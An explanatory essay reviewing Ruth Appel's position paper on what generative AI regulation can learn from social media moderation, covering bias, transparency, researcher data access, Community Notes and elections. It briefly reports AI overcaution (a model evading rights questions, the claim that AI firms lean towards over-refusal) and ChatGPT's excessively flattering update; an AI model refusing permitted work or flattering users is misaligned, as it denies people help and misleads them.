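# "Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation": Ruth Appel's ICML 2025 position paper

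## What does the paper claim, and does its comparison hold?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. On social media such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, users publish content for one another, and software chooses what each of them sees. Both industries require content moderation, which means deciding what a platform shows or a model produces, and acting on that decision. Legislators, companies and researchers have argued about moderation on social media for about two decades. The argument about chatbots began in earnest only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

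In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation* (2025), Ruth Appel argues that people who write rules for generative AI can save time and avoid some mistakes by studying what happened when others regulated social media platforms. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, listed the paper in 2024, and Appel posted a preprint on 15 December of that year. ICML, another large machine learning conference, published the final version in July 2025. A talk on the paper opened ICML's session on AI regulation and safety, *Oral 2B Positions*, on 15 July.

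The central claim became slightly stricter between the preprint and the ICML version. In the preprint, *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) draws on "the debates and evidence" about social media regulation. In the ICML abstract she mentions only evidence, which is a harder standard to meet because a long debate about a measure shows that people cared about it but doesn't show whether it worked.

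### The dispute and the author

Appel begins with the observation that people strongly agree generative AI needs regulation but disagree just as strongly about the form. One camp would mostly extend existing laws. The other thinks that only entirely new laws will make the technology benefit society. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe the same split in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, where some people see a fundamentally new class of technology that calls for new institutions and others warn against recreating what already exists. The history of social media is useful to both camps because platforms have been subject to both kinds of law. Defamation and privacy laws predate them, while the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a recent statute for online services. The EU placed ChatGPT under the DSA in August 2026.

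Appel concentrates on content moderation and mostly leaves out copyright, energy use and the job market. She uses "regulation" broadly to include companies' own rules as well as laws, so a platform's decision to set up an outside board for moderation appeals counts as a precedent just as an act of parliament does. This gives her far more cases to learn from. But a company can drop its own rule when the rule becomes expensive or unpopular, but not a law, so a lesson about self-regulation (rules that companies adopt without any legal duty) may be a poor guide for a legislator.

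Appel came to AI regulation from research on social media. Stanford Impact Labs, in *Ruth Appel*, lists her as a postdoctoral fellow for 2024–2025 and describes her doctoral project, with Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, on whether partisanship keeps Americans from agreeing about what content is harmful and what counts as censorship. Appel reports on her homepage that partisans disagree about moderation partly because they disagree about facts, but also because they want different things even when they agree on the facts. She has since studied political bias in AI as well. In *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that nobody can build a model free of biased human input, but that developers can and should approximate neutrality.

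Appel has ties to companies on both sides of the comparison. The preprint discloses two research projects with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. On her homepage she describes leading one such collaboration, which used activity logs and surveys from millions of US Facebook users to study deceptive networks. After the ICML talk, Anthropic began publishing work that lists her as an author. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) and the January 2026 report of the same name (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues) both list her as a lead author. Shen, Appel and colleagues (2025) released Anthropic's test of how its models handle opposing political views in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1*. Anthropic's reports do not give her job title. These ties do not affect the logic of the comparison, but they have some bearing on the recommendations, two of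 which would bring more data and support to researchers in her field.

### Twenty-one features

The comparison rests on a table of affordances, by which Appel means features that characterise a medium, such as whether it records what users do. She adapts the approach from Herbert Clark, a psycholinguist who listed the features of face-to-face conversation and then asked which of them other media share. Two people talking in a room can see and hear each other and respond at once, but their speech leaves no record. On a telephone call, they can still respond at once but can't see each other. A letter allows neither but leaves a record. The method is useful because it breaks a vague question, such as whether a chatbot is like Facebook, into many small ones with fairly definite answers.

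Generative AI and social media share 12 of the 21 features in Appel's table. Both record what users do, and both moderate content. Both personalise, so two people who open the same app or type the same question may see different things. Both are also opaque, because an outsider cannot easily tell why a ranking system promoted a post or why a model chose one answer over another.

The other nine features differ. A chatbot user talks with the system itself, while a Facebook user mostly talks to other people. A language model is general-purpose, so the same one can debug a program and draft a condolence letter. It can also produce endless content, while a traditional feed depends on what people post. Social media platforms connect users with one another, which chatbots in their original form do not.

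The differences that matter most for the argument concern moderation. A platform usually takes down a post after it has been up for a while, and the post's author notices that it is gone. A developer moderates a model mainly through training and filters, before the user sees anything. The user gets an answer, perhaps a bland or evasive one, and cannot see the answer the model would otherwise have given.

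### From shared features to shared lessons

The inference from the table to policy runs roughly as follows.

1. Generative AI and social media share the features that make moderation unavoidable.
2. Whoever moderates has to draw lines between acceptable and unacceptable content, and people disagree about those lines.
3. So AI companies face the disputes that platforms faced. Appel's leading example is the charge of political bias, which critics once brought against the ranking of posts and now bring against the text and images that models produce.
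4. The differences between the media are mostly differences of degree.
5. So what people learned about handling the disputes on platforms is a reasonable starting point for AI.

The second step is the best supported, thanks to Appel's own earlier research. A gap in partisans' preferences about moderation comes from the public rather than the technology, so one would expect it wherever a company has to decide what millions of people may see. If partisans disagreed only about facts, better fact-checking might settle the disagreement, and it might look quite different in a medium with other facts at stake. That the gap will carry over to generative AI is still only an expectation, and on her homepage Appel describes a follow-up study of partisan preferences for moderation there as work in progress.

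Other researchers have reached the third step in different ways. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), a study of how language models moderate social topics over time, draws on research about Instagram creators who lost reach because of discriminatory moderation and about generative AI that suppresses speech about identity. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a comparison close to Appel's and also concludes that important lessons from social media moderation still apply to language models.

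The first step is weaker than it seems, because neither recording users' activity nor opacity obliges a company to moderate. That obligation comes from some mixture of law, advertisers, public anger and the company's own views about what it wants to be responsible for. Most of these pressures also apply to AI companies, so the conclusion still holds, but for reasons that a list of affordances leaves out. If the pressures differ, the moderation may differ too.

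### What the count leaves out

The count of twelve similarities and nine differences depends on how the rows are divided, so it doesn't show that the two media are more alike than different. Content moderation is listed as a similarity, while its invisibility and its timing are listed as differences. Merging these rows or splitting them further would change the count without any change in the media. The rows also differ in importance. The fact that both media keep records is relevant to privacy regulation, but whether the company itself wrote the offending sentence may decide a lawsuit.

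The analogy is weakest on that difference. A platform mostly carries what other people have written. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects it from most liability for such content, and much of the history of platform moderation took place under that protection. A model composes its own answers, so it is doubtful whether Section 230 covers them. Appel includes a caveat about liability in the preprint. Wang and colleagues note that people have already sued over libel that models allegedly produced.

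AI companies will not necessarily face heavier liability than platforms did. Wang and colleagues note that courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could foresee, and the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee most of its uses. Nobody holds telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by telephone. A chatbot's developer is closer than a platform to being the author of the output users see, but knows less than most manufacturers about how its product will be used. The history of social media offers little guidance on liability in that situation.

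Authorship changes incentives as well as law. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* argues that users of generative AI consume what the company's own software has produced, which gives the company reason to set stricter standards than a platform would. If so, the typical failure may also differ. Critics faulted platforms both for leaving harmful posts up and for taking harmless ones down, whereas a company responsible for everything its software writes will lean towards refusing too much. A regulator who learns from social media only that companies moderate too little could make this worse.

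Wang and colleagues raise a broader objection, although they don't write about social media. They compare general-purpose AI with task-specific AI, which predicts one defined outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Regulators spent a decade building tools for task-specific systems in hiring, credit and housing, and those tools rely on assumptions that don't hold for general-purpose AI. An auditor of a credit-scoring model knows what the model is for, can define the range of inputs it will receive, and can expect a second auditor to get the same result. An auditor of a general-purpose model can't rely on any of this, because the model has no single task, people use it in ways its developer never tested, and its behaviour changes with fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and with the wording of the request.

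They give New Mexico's bill HB 60 as an example of what happens when a legislature ignores this. The bill defines AI to include systems that generate content, and then requires disclosure of the datasets' owners and of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a tenant-screening model with a few dozen variables, but it has no clear meaning for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

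Social media platforms and generative AI models also differ in who controls them. One company usually builds, runs and moderates a platform, but a general-purpose model may pass from its developer to a second firm that fine-tunes it and a third that puts it inside a product. Wang and colleagues argue that these firms' contributions cannot be neatly separated to see who caused what. This is even harder when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run it.

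A fair amount of this objection applies to Appel's case, because the systems that rank posts or detect hate speech are task-specific in the sense Wang and colleagues intend. An outside researcher can ask whether a ranking system demoted one party's posts and expect a reasonably stable answer. If the researcher asks whether a chatbot favours one party, the results depend on how the questions are phrased and which product the model is in. The objection is therefore strong against instruments such as audits, but much weaker against the concerns behind them. Wang and colleagues want regulators to target uses and consequences rather than technical properties. Appel's areas of concern, such as the wellbeing of young people and the integrity of elections, are consequences, so she could accept most of their paper without giving up most of her own.

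Appel anticipates the objection that generative AI and social media differ. She replies in the preprint that an analogy can be illuminating but incomplete, and she does not claim that the two media are the same. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the whole comparison because of those differences, but less so to someone who doubts that a particular measure will transfer, because the analogy might fail for that measure. The comparison can suggest measures to try, but whether one is worth trying depends on how it fared on social media and whether generative AI shares the feature that made it work there.

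### The same table in 2026

Appel drew up her table in 2024, and the products have changed a lot since. The analogy has become stronger for AI that people read, watch and chat with, but weaker for AI that does work on their behalf.

Endless content no longer cleanly distinguishes social media from generative AI. In the autumn of 2025 Meta launched Vibes, which Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, described as an attempt at TikTok's short-video model with hardly any humans involved. Connections between users no longer cleanly distinguish the two either. Meta's app Pocket lets people make small games by describing them to an AI, and Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*, reported that it also has a social feed for browsing what others have made. By late August the app was available across the US, according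 to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*. Meta's image generator also draws on Instagram for social context, as the company explained in *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* in July 2026. OpenAI, which started with a chatbot rather than a social network, added group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025.

Most of these examples come from a single company that already owned social networks. They show a platform adding generative AI more than chatbots becoming platforms. The distinction matters to regulators because an AI video in a social feed raises the old questions about feeds, and rules for feeds may already cover it, whereas a private conversation with a chatbot is different.

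Revenue is a better sign of convergence, because in this case the chatbot itself has changed. The preprint contrasts the two industries' business models, which clearly differed in 2024, when platforms relied on advertising and AI companies sold subscriptions and access to their models. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the advertising service was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. Advertising gives a company a reason to keep people talking and to worry about what appears beside the advertisements, and both motives shaped moderation on social media platforms.

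The change is real but still small. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published at the end of August, puts the company's advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and its weekly users at more than a billion, which is less than a dollar a year per user. OpenAI calls advertising one pillar of its business, alongside subscriptions, sales to companies and usage-based access for developers. Its subscribers are paying customers, which Facebook's users never were.

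Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, make generative AI less like social media. Some of the best figures come from later work by Appel and colleagues, who sorted conversations with Claude by how people worked with it. The share in which users handed over a whole task with minimal back-and-forth rose from 27% in the earliest sample, from December 2024 and January 2025, to 39% by August 2025. Among businesses that connect to Claude through their own software, 77% of use was automated. The report acknowledges that the rise may partly reflect a change in who uses Claude. The last round also used a newer model to sort the conversations. When the team repeated the sorting with the older model, the increase was smaller but still there.

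In the table, dialogue still separates generative AI from social media, but many users now have delegation as an alternative, which is even further from anything a platform offers. Being general-purpose also matters more when the system can act. Moderation deals with what people see, so it does little to help a company whose agent has deleted the wrong files or signed up for the wrong contract. In the ICML session where Appel spoke, South, Marro and colleagues argued that agents need authenticated delegation, a way to prove who authorised an agent and what it may do. According to ICML's summary, their talk also drew on the history of the internet, but it used the protocols that let people log in to websites rather than the rules about what people may post.

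## What does it recommend on bias, transparency and researcher access?

In February 2024 Gemini, Google's chatbot, drew German soldiers of the Second World War and the American founding fathers as people of colour. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from making pictures of people for several months. Appel compares the outcry to the older complaint that social media platforms censor conservatives. She first recommends that AI companies counter both bias and the perception of bias. These are different problems, since she found several studies that had found political bias in language models, but none that had shown platforms were biased against conservatives.

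On social media, it is hard to tell unequal treatment from unequal behaviour. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found in 2024 that Twitter had suspended accounts that shared pro-Trump hashtags before the 2020 election at a much higher rate than accounts that shared pro-Biden ones. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared much more news from unreliable sites, even when politically balanced groups of laypeople judged the sites' reliability. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced the same gap. Some evidence on how platforms rank posts points in the opposite political direction. In an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) that Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in 2026, users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative opinions over seven weeks.

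The evidence of bias in language models has become stronger. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered political questions. On most of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Instructing a model to answer neutrally reduced the perceived slant, so developers can do something about it. But that probably wouldn't end the complaints, for a reason Appel herself helped to establish.

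### Disagreement about facts and about rules

In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) tested whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about moderation because they disagree about facts or because they have different preferences. They also considered a third explanation, that people protect false claims that help their own party.

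To separate these explanations, they ran an experiment within a national survey in the summer of 2021 and analysed answers from 1,120 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each respondent saw one headline that suited their own party and one that suited the other, and read that fact-checkers had established that both were false. The probability of saying the platform should remove a headline was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. The probability of regarding removal as censorship was 0.29 for Democrats and 0.65 for Republicans.

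Republicans were equally willing to remove a headline whichever party it favoured. Democrats were slightly less willing to remove headlines that favoured their own party, with support for removal falling from 0.75 to 0.64. That drop is much smaller than the 0.41 gap between the parties on headlines that favoured the other side.

Respondents still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate despite the label, so Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those who agreed that a headline was false. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely to want it removed. People who accept a fact-check may differ from those who reject it in ways the survey did not measure, but disagreement about facts seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

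This complicates a recommendation that relies heavily on transparency. Suppose a platform published every removal and correctly explained why each post was false. That might reassure a Republican who suspected a hidden bias against conservatives, but it would give a Republican who thinks platforms should leave false posts up a complete list of decisions to object to. If the same gap exists for chatbots, publishing a model's rules for political questions will have a similarly mixed effect. Measures that only supply information will therefore probably achieve less than measures that change who makes the rules.

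### What platforms tried

Explanations to users are the simplest of the measures. Facebook, for example, added a "Why am I seeing this post?" button to its feed. Explanations also seem to affect how people behave. In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues found that giving users a reason for a removal lowered the odds that moderators would remove their later posts. Chatbot users usually haven't posted anything that could be removed, but an explanation could at least show them that the model has left something out. It would be harder to know whether the explanation was true, since a model's account of why it refused is also generated text.

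Facebook also commissioned outside audits. For one published in 2019, the former Republican senator Jon Kyl and his law firm interviewed 133 conservative politicians, groups and users. Kyl reported their worries but did not measure whether Facebook treated conservative posts differently, so the review could not establish whether the platform was biased against them. Auditors of an AI model can test for bias directly by asking it matching questions from the left and the right as many times as they like.

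Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts including lawyers, journalists and academics, is the most elaborate precedent. It began taking cases in October 2020. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts, but not its wider policy recommendations. In its best-known case, in May 2021, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but objected that no rule allowed an indefinite suspension. The company then limited the suspension to two years.

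Critics point out that Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, and that the board decides only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. The board's influence over general policy has also been weak. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board complained in April that the company had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure.

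Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, Carozza and Nossel (2025), address AI companies directly in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. But an AI company would need a different kind of board. Meta's board can settle a case by restoring a deleted post, but a ruling on one chatbot answer would settle very little, because the model may answer the next user differently. An AI company's board would have to review the instructions and training behind the answers. Those are matters of general policy, on which Meta's board can only advise.

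Democratic input goes further by giving users a say in the rules. Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let users vote on its policies, but the results were binding only if 30% of users took part. About 670,000 of roughly a billion users took part in the last vote. Nearly nine in ten of them opposed the company's proposals, which included abolishing the votes, but Facebook adopted them anyway. Smaller panels are more practical. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on those principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own, although the two models had similar political leanings.

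Voting suits a disagreement over preferences better than explanation does, but some people still lose the vote. Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, avoids this by letting each server set its own moderation rules. Users who dislike one server can move to another and still follow people elsewhere. Mastodon reached about 2.5 million monthly users in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many of the newcomers soon left. This model may suit chatbots better than social networks, because people can switch chatbots without losing touch with friends.

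### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) include a similar idea among eight techniques for bringing AI closer to neutrality. They argue that full neutrality faces obstacles beyond biased human input, because a moderate view is itself a political position and declining to take a side favours whichever side is already stronger. Each technique also has a drawback.

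In "neutrality through diversity", models with different leanings coexist and users choose among them. This requires that the models differ and that users know each one's leaning, but Fisher and colleagues note that most models lean liberal. The main danger is that a wider range of models will include unsafe ones. Musk has promoted Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, as an alternative to "woke" models. In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot praised Hitler on X.

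Refusal is much simpler, because a model that declines a political question expresses no opinion on it, and the user can easily tell that it declined. But the user gets no help, and a model that refuses one side's questions more often than the other's is biased overall, even if each refusal looks neutral.

Under "reasonable pluralism", the model presents all reasonable viewpoints. The user learns more, but the developer has to decide which views are reasonable, and a weak view may seem more credible next to a strong one. The team's test of four models shows this drawback. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%. On questions of political opinion, where the researchers wanted several viewpoints, GPT-4o gave them 99.3% of the time, while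 R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave biased answers to about 21%.

These figures are a rough guide at best. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement. The researchers also chose which technique counted as right for each type of question, and another team, or Democrats and Republicans, might reasonably choose differently. Developers can approximate neutrality even though they can't achieve it perfectly, but people can still disagree about which approximation they want.

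### Access for researchers

Claims of bias are easier to settle when outside researchers can examine the data. Appel wants AI companies to support such research and says good access requires adequate resources, suitable incentives, shared knowledge, documentation, timeliness and privacy protection. Social media has a poor record of meeting these conditions, even in the more ambitious projects.

In the Facebook and Instagram Election Study, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users for the 2020 US election. The study had ample resources, and the academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their main papers. But the first results appeared only in July 2023. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought the research was sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics relied on Meta's staff to tell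 them what data existed. Documentation was also a problem. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that during the study period Meta had made emergency ranking changes that reduced misinformation, which may have made the ordinary algorithm look more benign than it was.

Companies can also withdraw permission. In 2023, Twitter ended free academic use of its API, which researchers used to download posts, and a year later Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), researchers are losing access while public data is increasingly monetized through advertisers, data brokers and AI training.

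Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to platform data, so they no longer depend on the platforms' permission. It covers the largest platforms and search engines, now including ChatGPT, but only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to minors. Researchers request public data, such as politicians' posts, from the platform itself. For non-public data, such as what users saw in their feeds, they apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, decides. If it approves, the platform may propose changes but cannot simply refuse (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, *Open Sesame?*, 2026).

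Access to public data has improved. TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. In a small, unrepresentative sample that Klinger and colleagues cite, applicants waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X and 32 from TikTok.

Access to non-public data has barely begun. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators had not approved any applications, Bruns wrote in September in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), reporting on a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller.

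In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. The applicants worked full time at two universities but had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Much of the official guidance did not exist when they applied, but they accept part of the blame. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start.

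Few research groups can call on so many people. Funding is another obstacle, because applicants must show that they have money for the project, while funders usually want to see that the data is available first. Researchers also lack shared knowledge. In *The Great Data Standoff*, Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues describe a standoff over requests for specific data. Researchers often have to guess what data a platform holds, and Bruns reports that the catalogues meant to list it are still superficial. Some of these problems will shrink as regulators gain experience. But the burden of proof will probably stay high, and Goanta and Iamnitchi think such sensitive data justifies strict safeguards.

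So far the EU has penalised only one platform over researcher access. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, Chan reported in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*. The Commission found that X had prevented independent access by researchers and that its application procedures were full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The fine also covered breaches concerning X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive.

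The EU accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the case, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). Researchers who lost Twitter's free API in 2023 waited about three years for the regulator and the company to agree on a remedy, which is too long for anyone who wants to study an election in time for the findings to affect the next one.

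Privacy is the condition most likely to cause problems for AI. Bellissens of the European Audiovisual Observatory reported that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also given researchers too little access. TikTok replied that looser safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. That argument clearly serves a platform's interests, but it is stronger for chatbots because people tell them things they would never post.

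### What AI companies disclose

Researchers can question a chatbot themselves, as Fisher and colleagues did, an option they never had with Facebook's feed. But they cannot see other users' questions or the replies they get, which matter more for judging the chatbot's influence on an election.

Companies disclose little about this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Usage data, the effects of models on society, training data and computing power were among the topics developers disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

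The average fell partly because the team made several indicators harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. The decline in cooperation is clearer. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit transparency reports, but only 30% did in 2025.

Researchers who test models without a company's help take a legal risk. Terms of use often forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, which testers may need to do, and the developer can close a tester's account or threaten to sue. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre asked developers for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research or suspend accounts for it. That October, the US Copyright Office advised against exempting research on AI bias from copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because it thought the obstacles came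 from companies' terms and account bans instead.

Protection therefore depends mostly on the companies. The 2025 index has one indicator for whether a developer has a protocol for giving outsiders credits to use its model, and another for whether it discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. As Wan and colleagues word the second indicator, a developer can meet it by stating its policy, without promising not to sue.

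## What does it recommend on safety, social research and global reach?

In her second recommendation, Appel urges AI companies to invest in trust and safety as the large social media platforms did. This part of a company deals with abuse, fraud, harm to minors, election interference and similar problems. She wants dedicated teams for young people's wellbeing, elections and deceptive campaigns. She also wants penalties that grow with repeated misuse, cooperation between companies, and a role for users. Since she wrote the preprint, Meta has abandoned some of its safety practices in the US.

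### Penalties and cooperation

Platforms rarely ban someone for a first offence. Under Twitter's March 2021 rules on COVID-19 misinformation, a second strike locked the account for 12 hours, a fourth locked it for a week, and a fifth led to permanent suspension. Some platforms also throttle accounts by limiting how often they can post or how many people see them.

Some evidence supports both warnings and bans. Mustafa Mikdat Yildirim and colleagues warned Twitter users who had posted hateful language that Twitter might suspend them. In the following week the share of hateful tweets fell by up to 10%, and perhaps by 15–20% with the most effective wording. Stefan McCabe and colleagues reported in 2024 that misinformation on Twitter fell after the company banned about 70,000 accounts following the attack on the US Capitol, although so much else happened that month that the bans may not explain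 the whole decline.

Banning users will probably work less well for chatbots than for social media. A banned Twitter user loses an audience that may have taken years to build, while a banned ChatGPT user loses little more than a chat history and can try to open another account. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the Russian operators whose accounts it banned in October 2026 had used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get access (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). People who run an open-weight model on their own computer don't need an account that a company could ban.

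This makes cooperation between companies more important. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded a forum whose members share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos and images so that others can find copies. AI companies have begun to cooperate on labelling. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership to add Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, to the images that OpenAI's products generate. The watermark can survive a screenshot, while metadata is usually lost.

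A watermark helps voters only if the platform where the image appears checks for it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, searched the public pages of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content, most often by applying their existing rules to it or by disclosing that AI made it. The others relied on their general moderation policies. These are written policies, so they are at best an upper limit on what the platforms enforce.

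### Community Notes

Appel's model for involving users is Birdwatch, which Twitter began testing in 2021 and later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm uses past ratings to identify which volunteers usually disagree, and publishes a note only if enough people from different sides rate it helpful. This suits the partisan conflict that Appel, Pan and Roberts found, because neither party can get a note published alone.

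Published notes reduce the later spread of misleading posts by an average of 61.2%, according to the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, which is based on 237,180 fact-checked chains of reposts. In a study described by the University of Rochester, authors were 32% more likely to delete their posts when a note had just passed the threshold for publication than when it had just missed it. Posts on either side of the threshold should otherwise be much alike, so publishing the notes probably caused the difference.

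But a study reported by Fortune (2025) found that more than 90% of notes on X are never published, and that the rest took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. By the time a note appears, most people who will share the post have usually done so. Notes cut reposts by about 46% once they are attached, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. According to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, the think tank Demos concluded that notes had failed to contain the false claims that fuelled the British riots of summer 2024.

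AI may help write community notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of X's notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18% of their notes were published, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. But human volunteers still have to rate every note, and most notes get too few ratings.

Community Notes seems hard to apply to private chatbot conversations, where no crowd sees the answers. Users can rate answers with a thumbs up or down, but these ratings don't require agreement between people who usually disagree, which is what made the notes useful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said that training on users' ratings had probably contributed. A closer equivalent to Community Notes would be to publish samples of a model's answers on disputed topics and have volunteers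 with differing political views rate them.

### The retreat from moderation

TikTok uses notes to supplement its fact-checkers, according to ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 and replaced it with notes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* states that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites press reports that Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers abroad for 2026, but with less money.

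No US law required Meta to check facts, so it could end its fact-checking programme simply by announcing it. AI companies could drop most of their voluntary measures in the same way. OpenAI, for example, bans political advertising in ChatGPT, but promises this only for "this cycle". The retreat suggests that a recommendation to invest in fact-checking and dedicated teams needs some legal duty behind it if the investment is to survive a change in politics or management, though it doesn't show that either was ineffective.

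### Young people

The evidence on young people and AI companions is still mostly descriptive. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced friends for most of them.

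Legislators have acted while the question is still open. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

Experience with social media gives reason to doubt that the reminders will work. In 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. Internal documents made public through a Kentucky lawsuit showed that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The procedure for suicidal users may well be more valuable, because it changes what the chatbot does at a dangerous moment instead of asking a teenager to stop.

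### Elections and influence campaigns

Chatbots can mislead voters without anyone intending it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from autumn 2025 and the following winter, and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

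OpenAI has since connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, a non-profit that works with election officials to compile registration deadlines and polling places. Both tests came before the connection went live, so they provide little evidence of how well it works. It is still a sensible measure, because a chatbot can give the official information as its answer, whereas social media platforms could only put a link to it beside a false post about voting.

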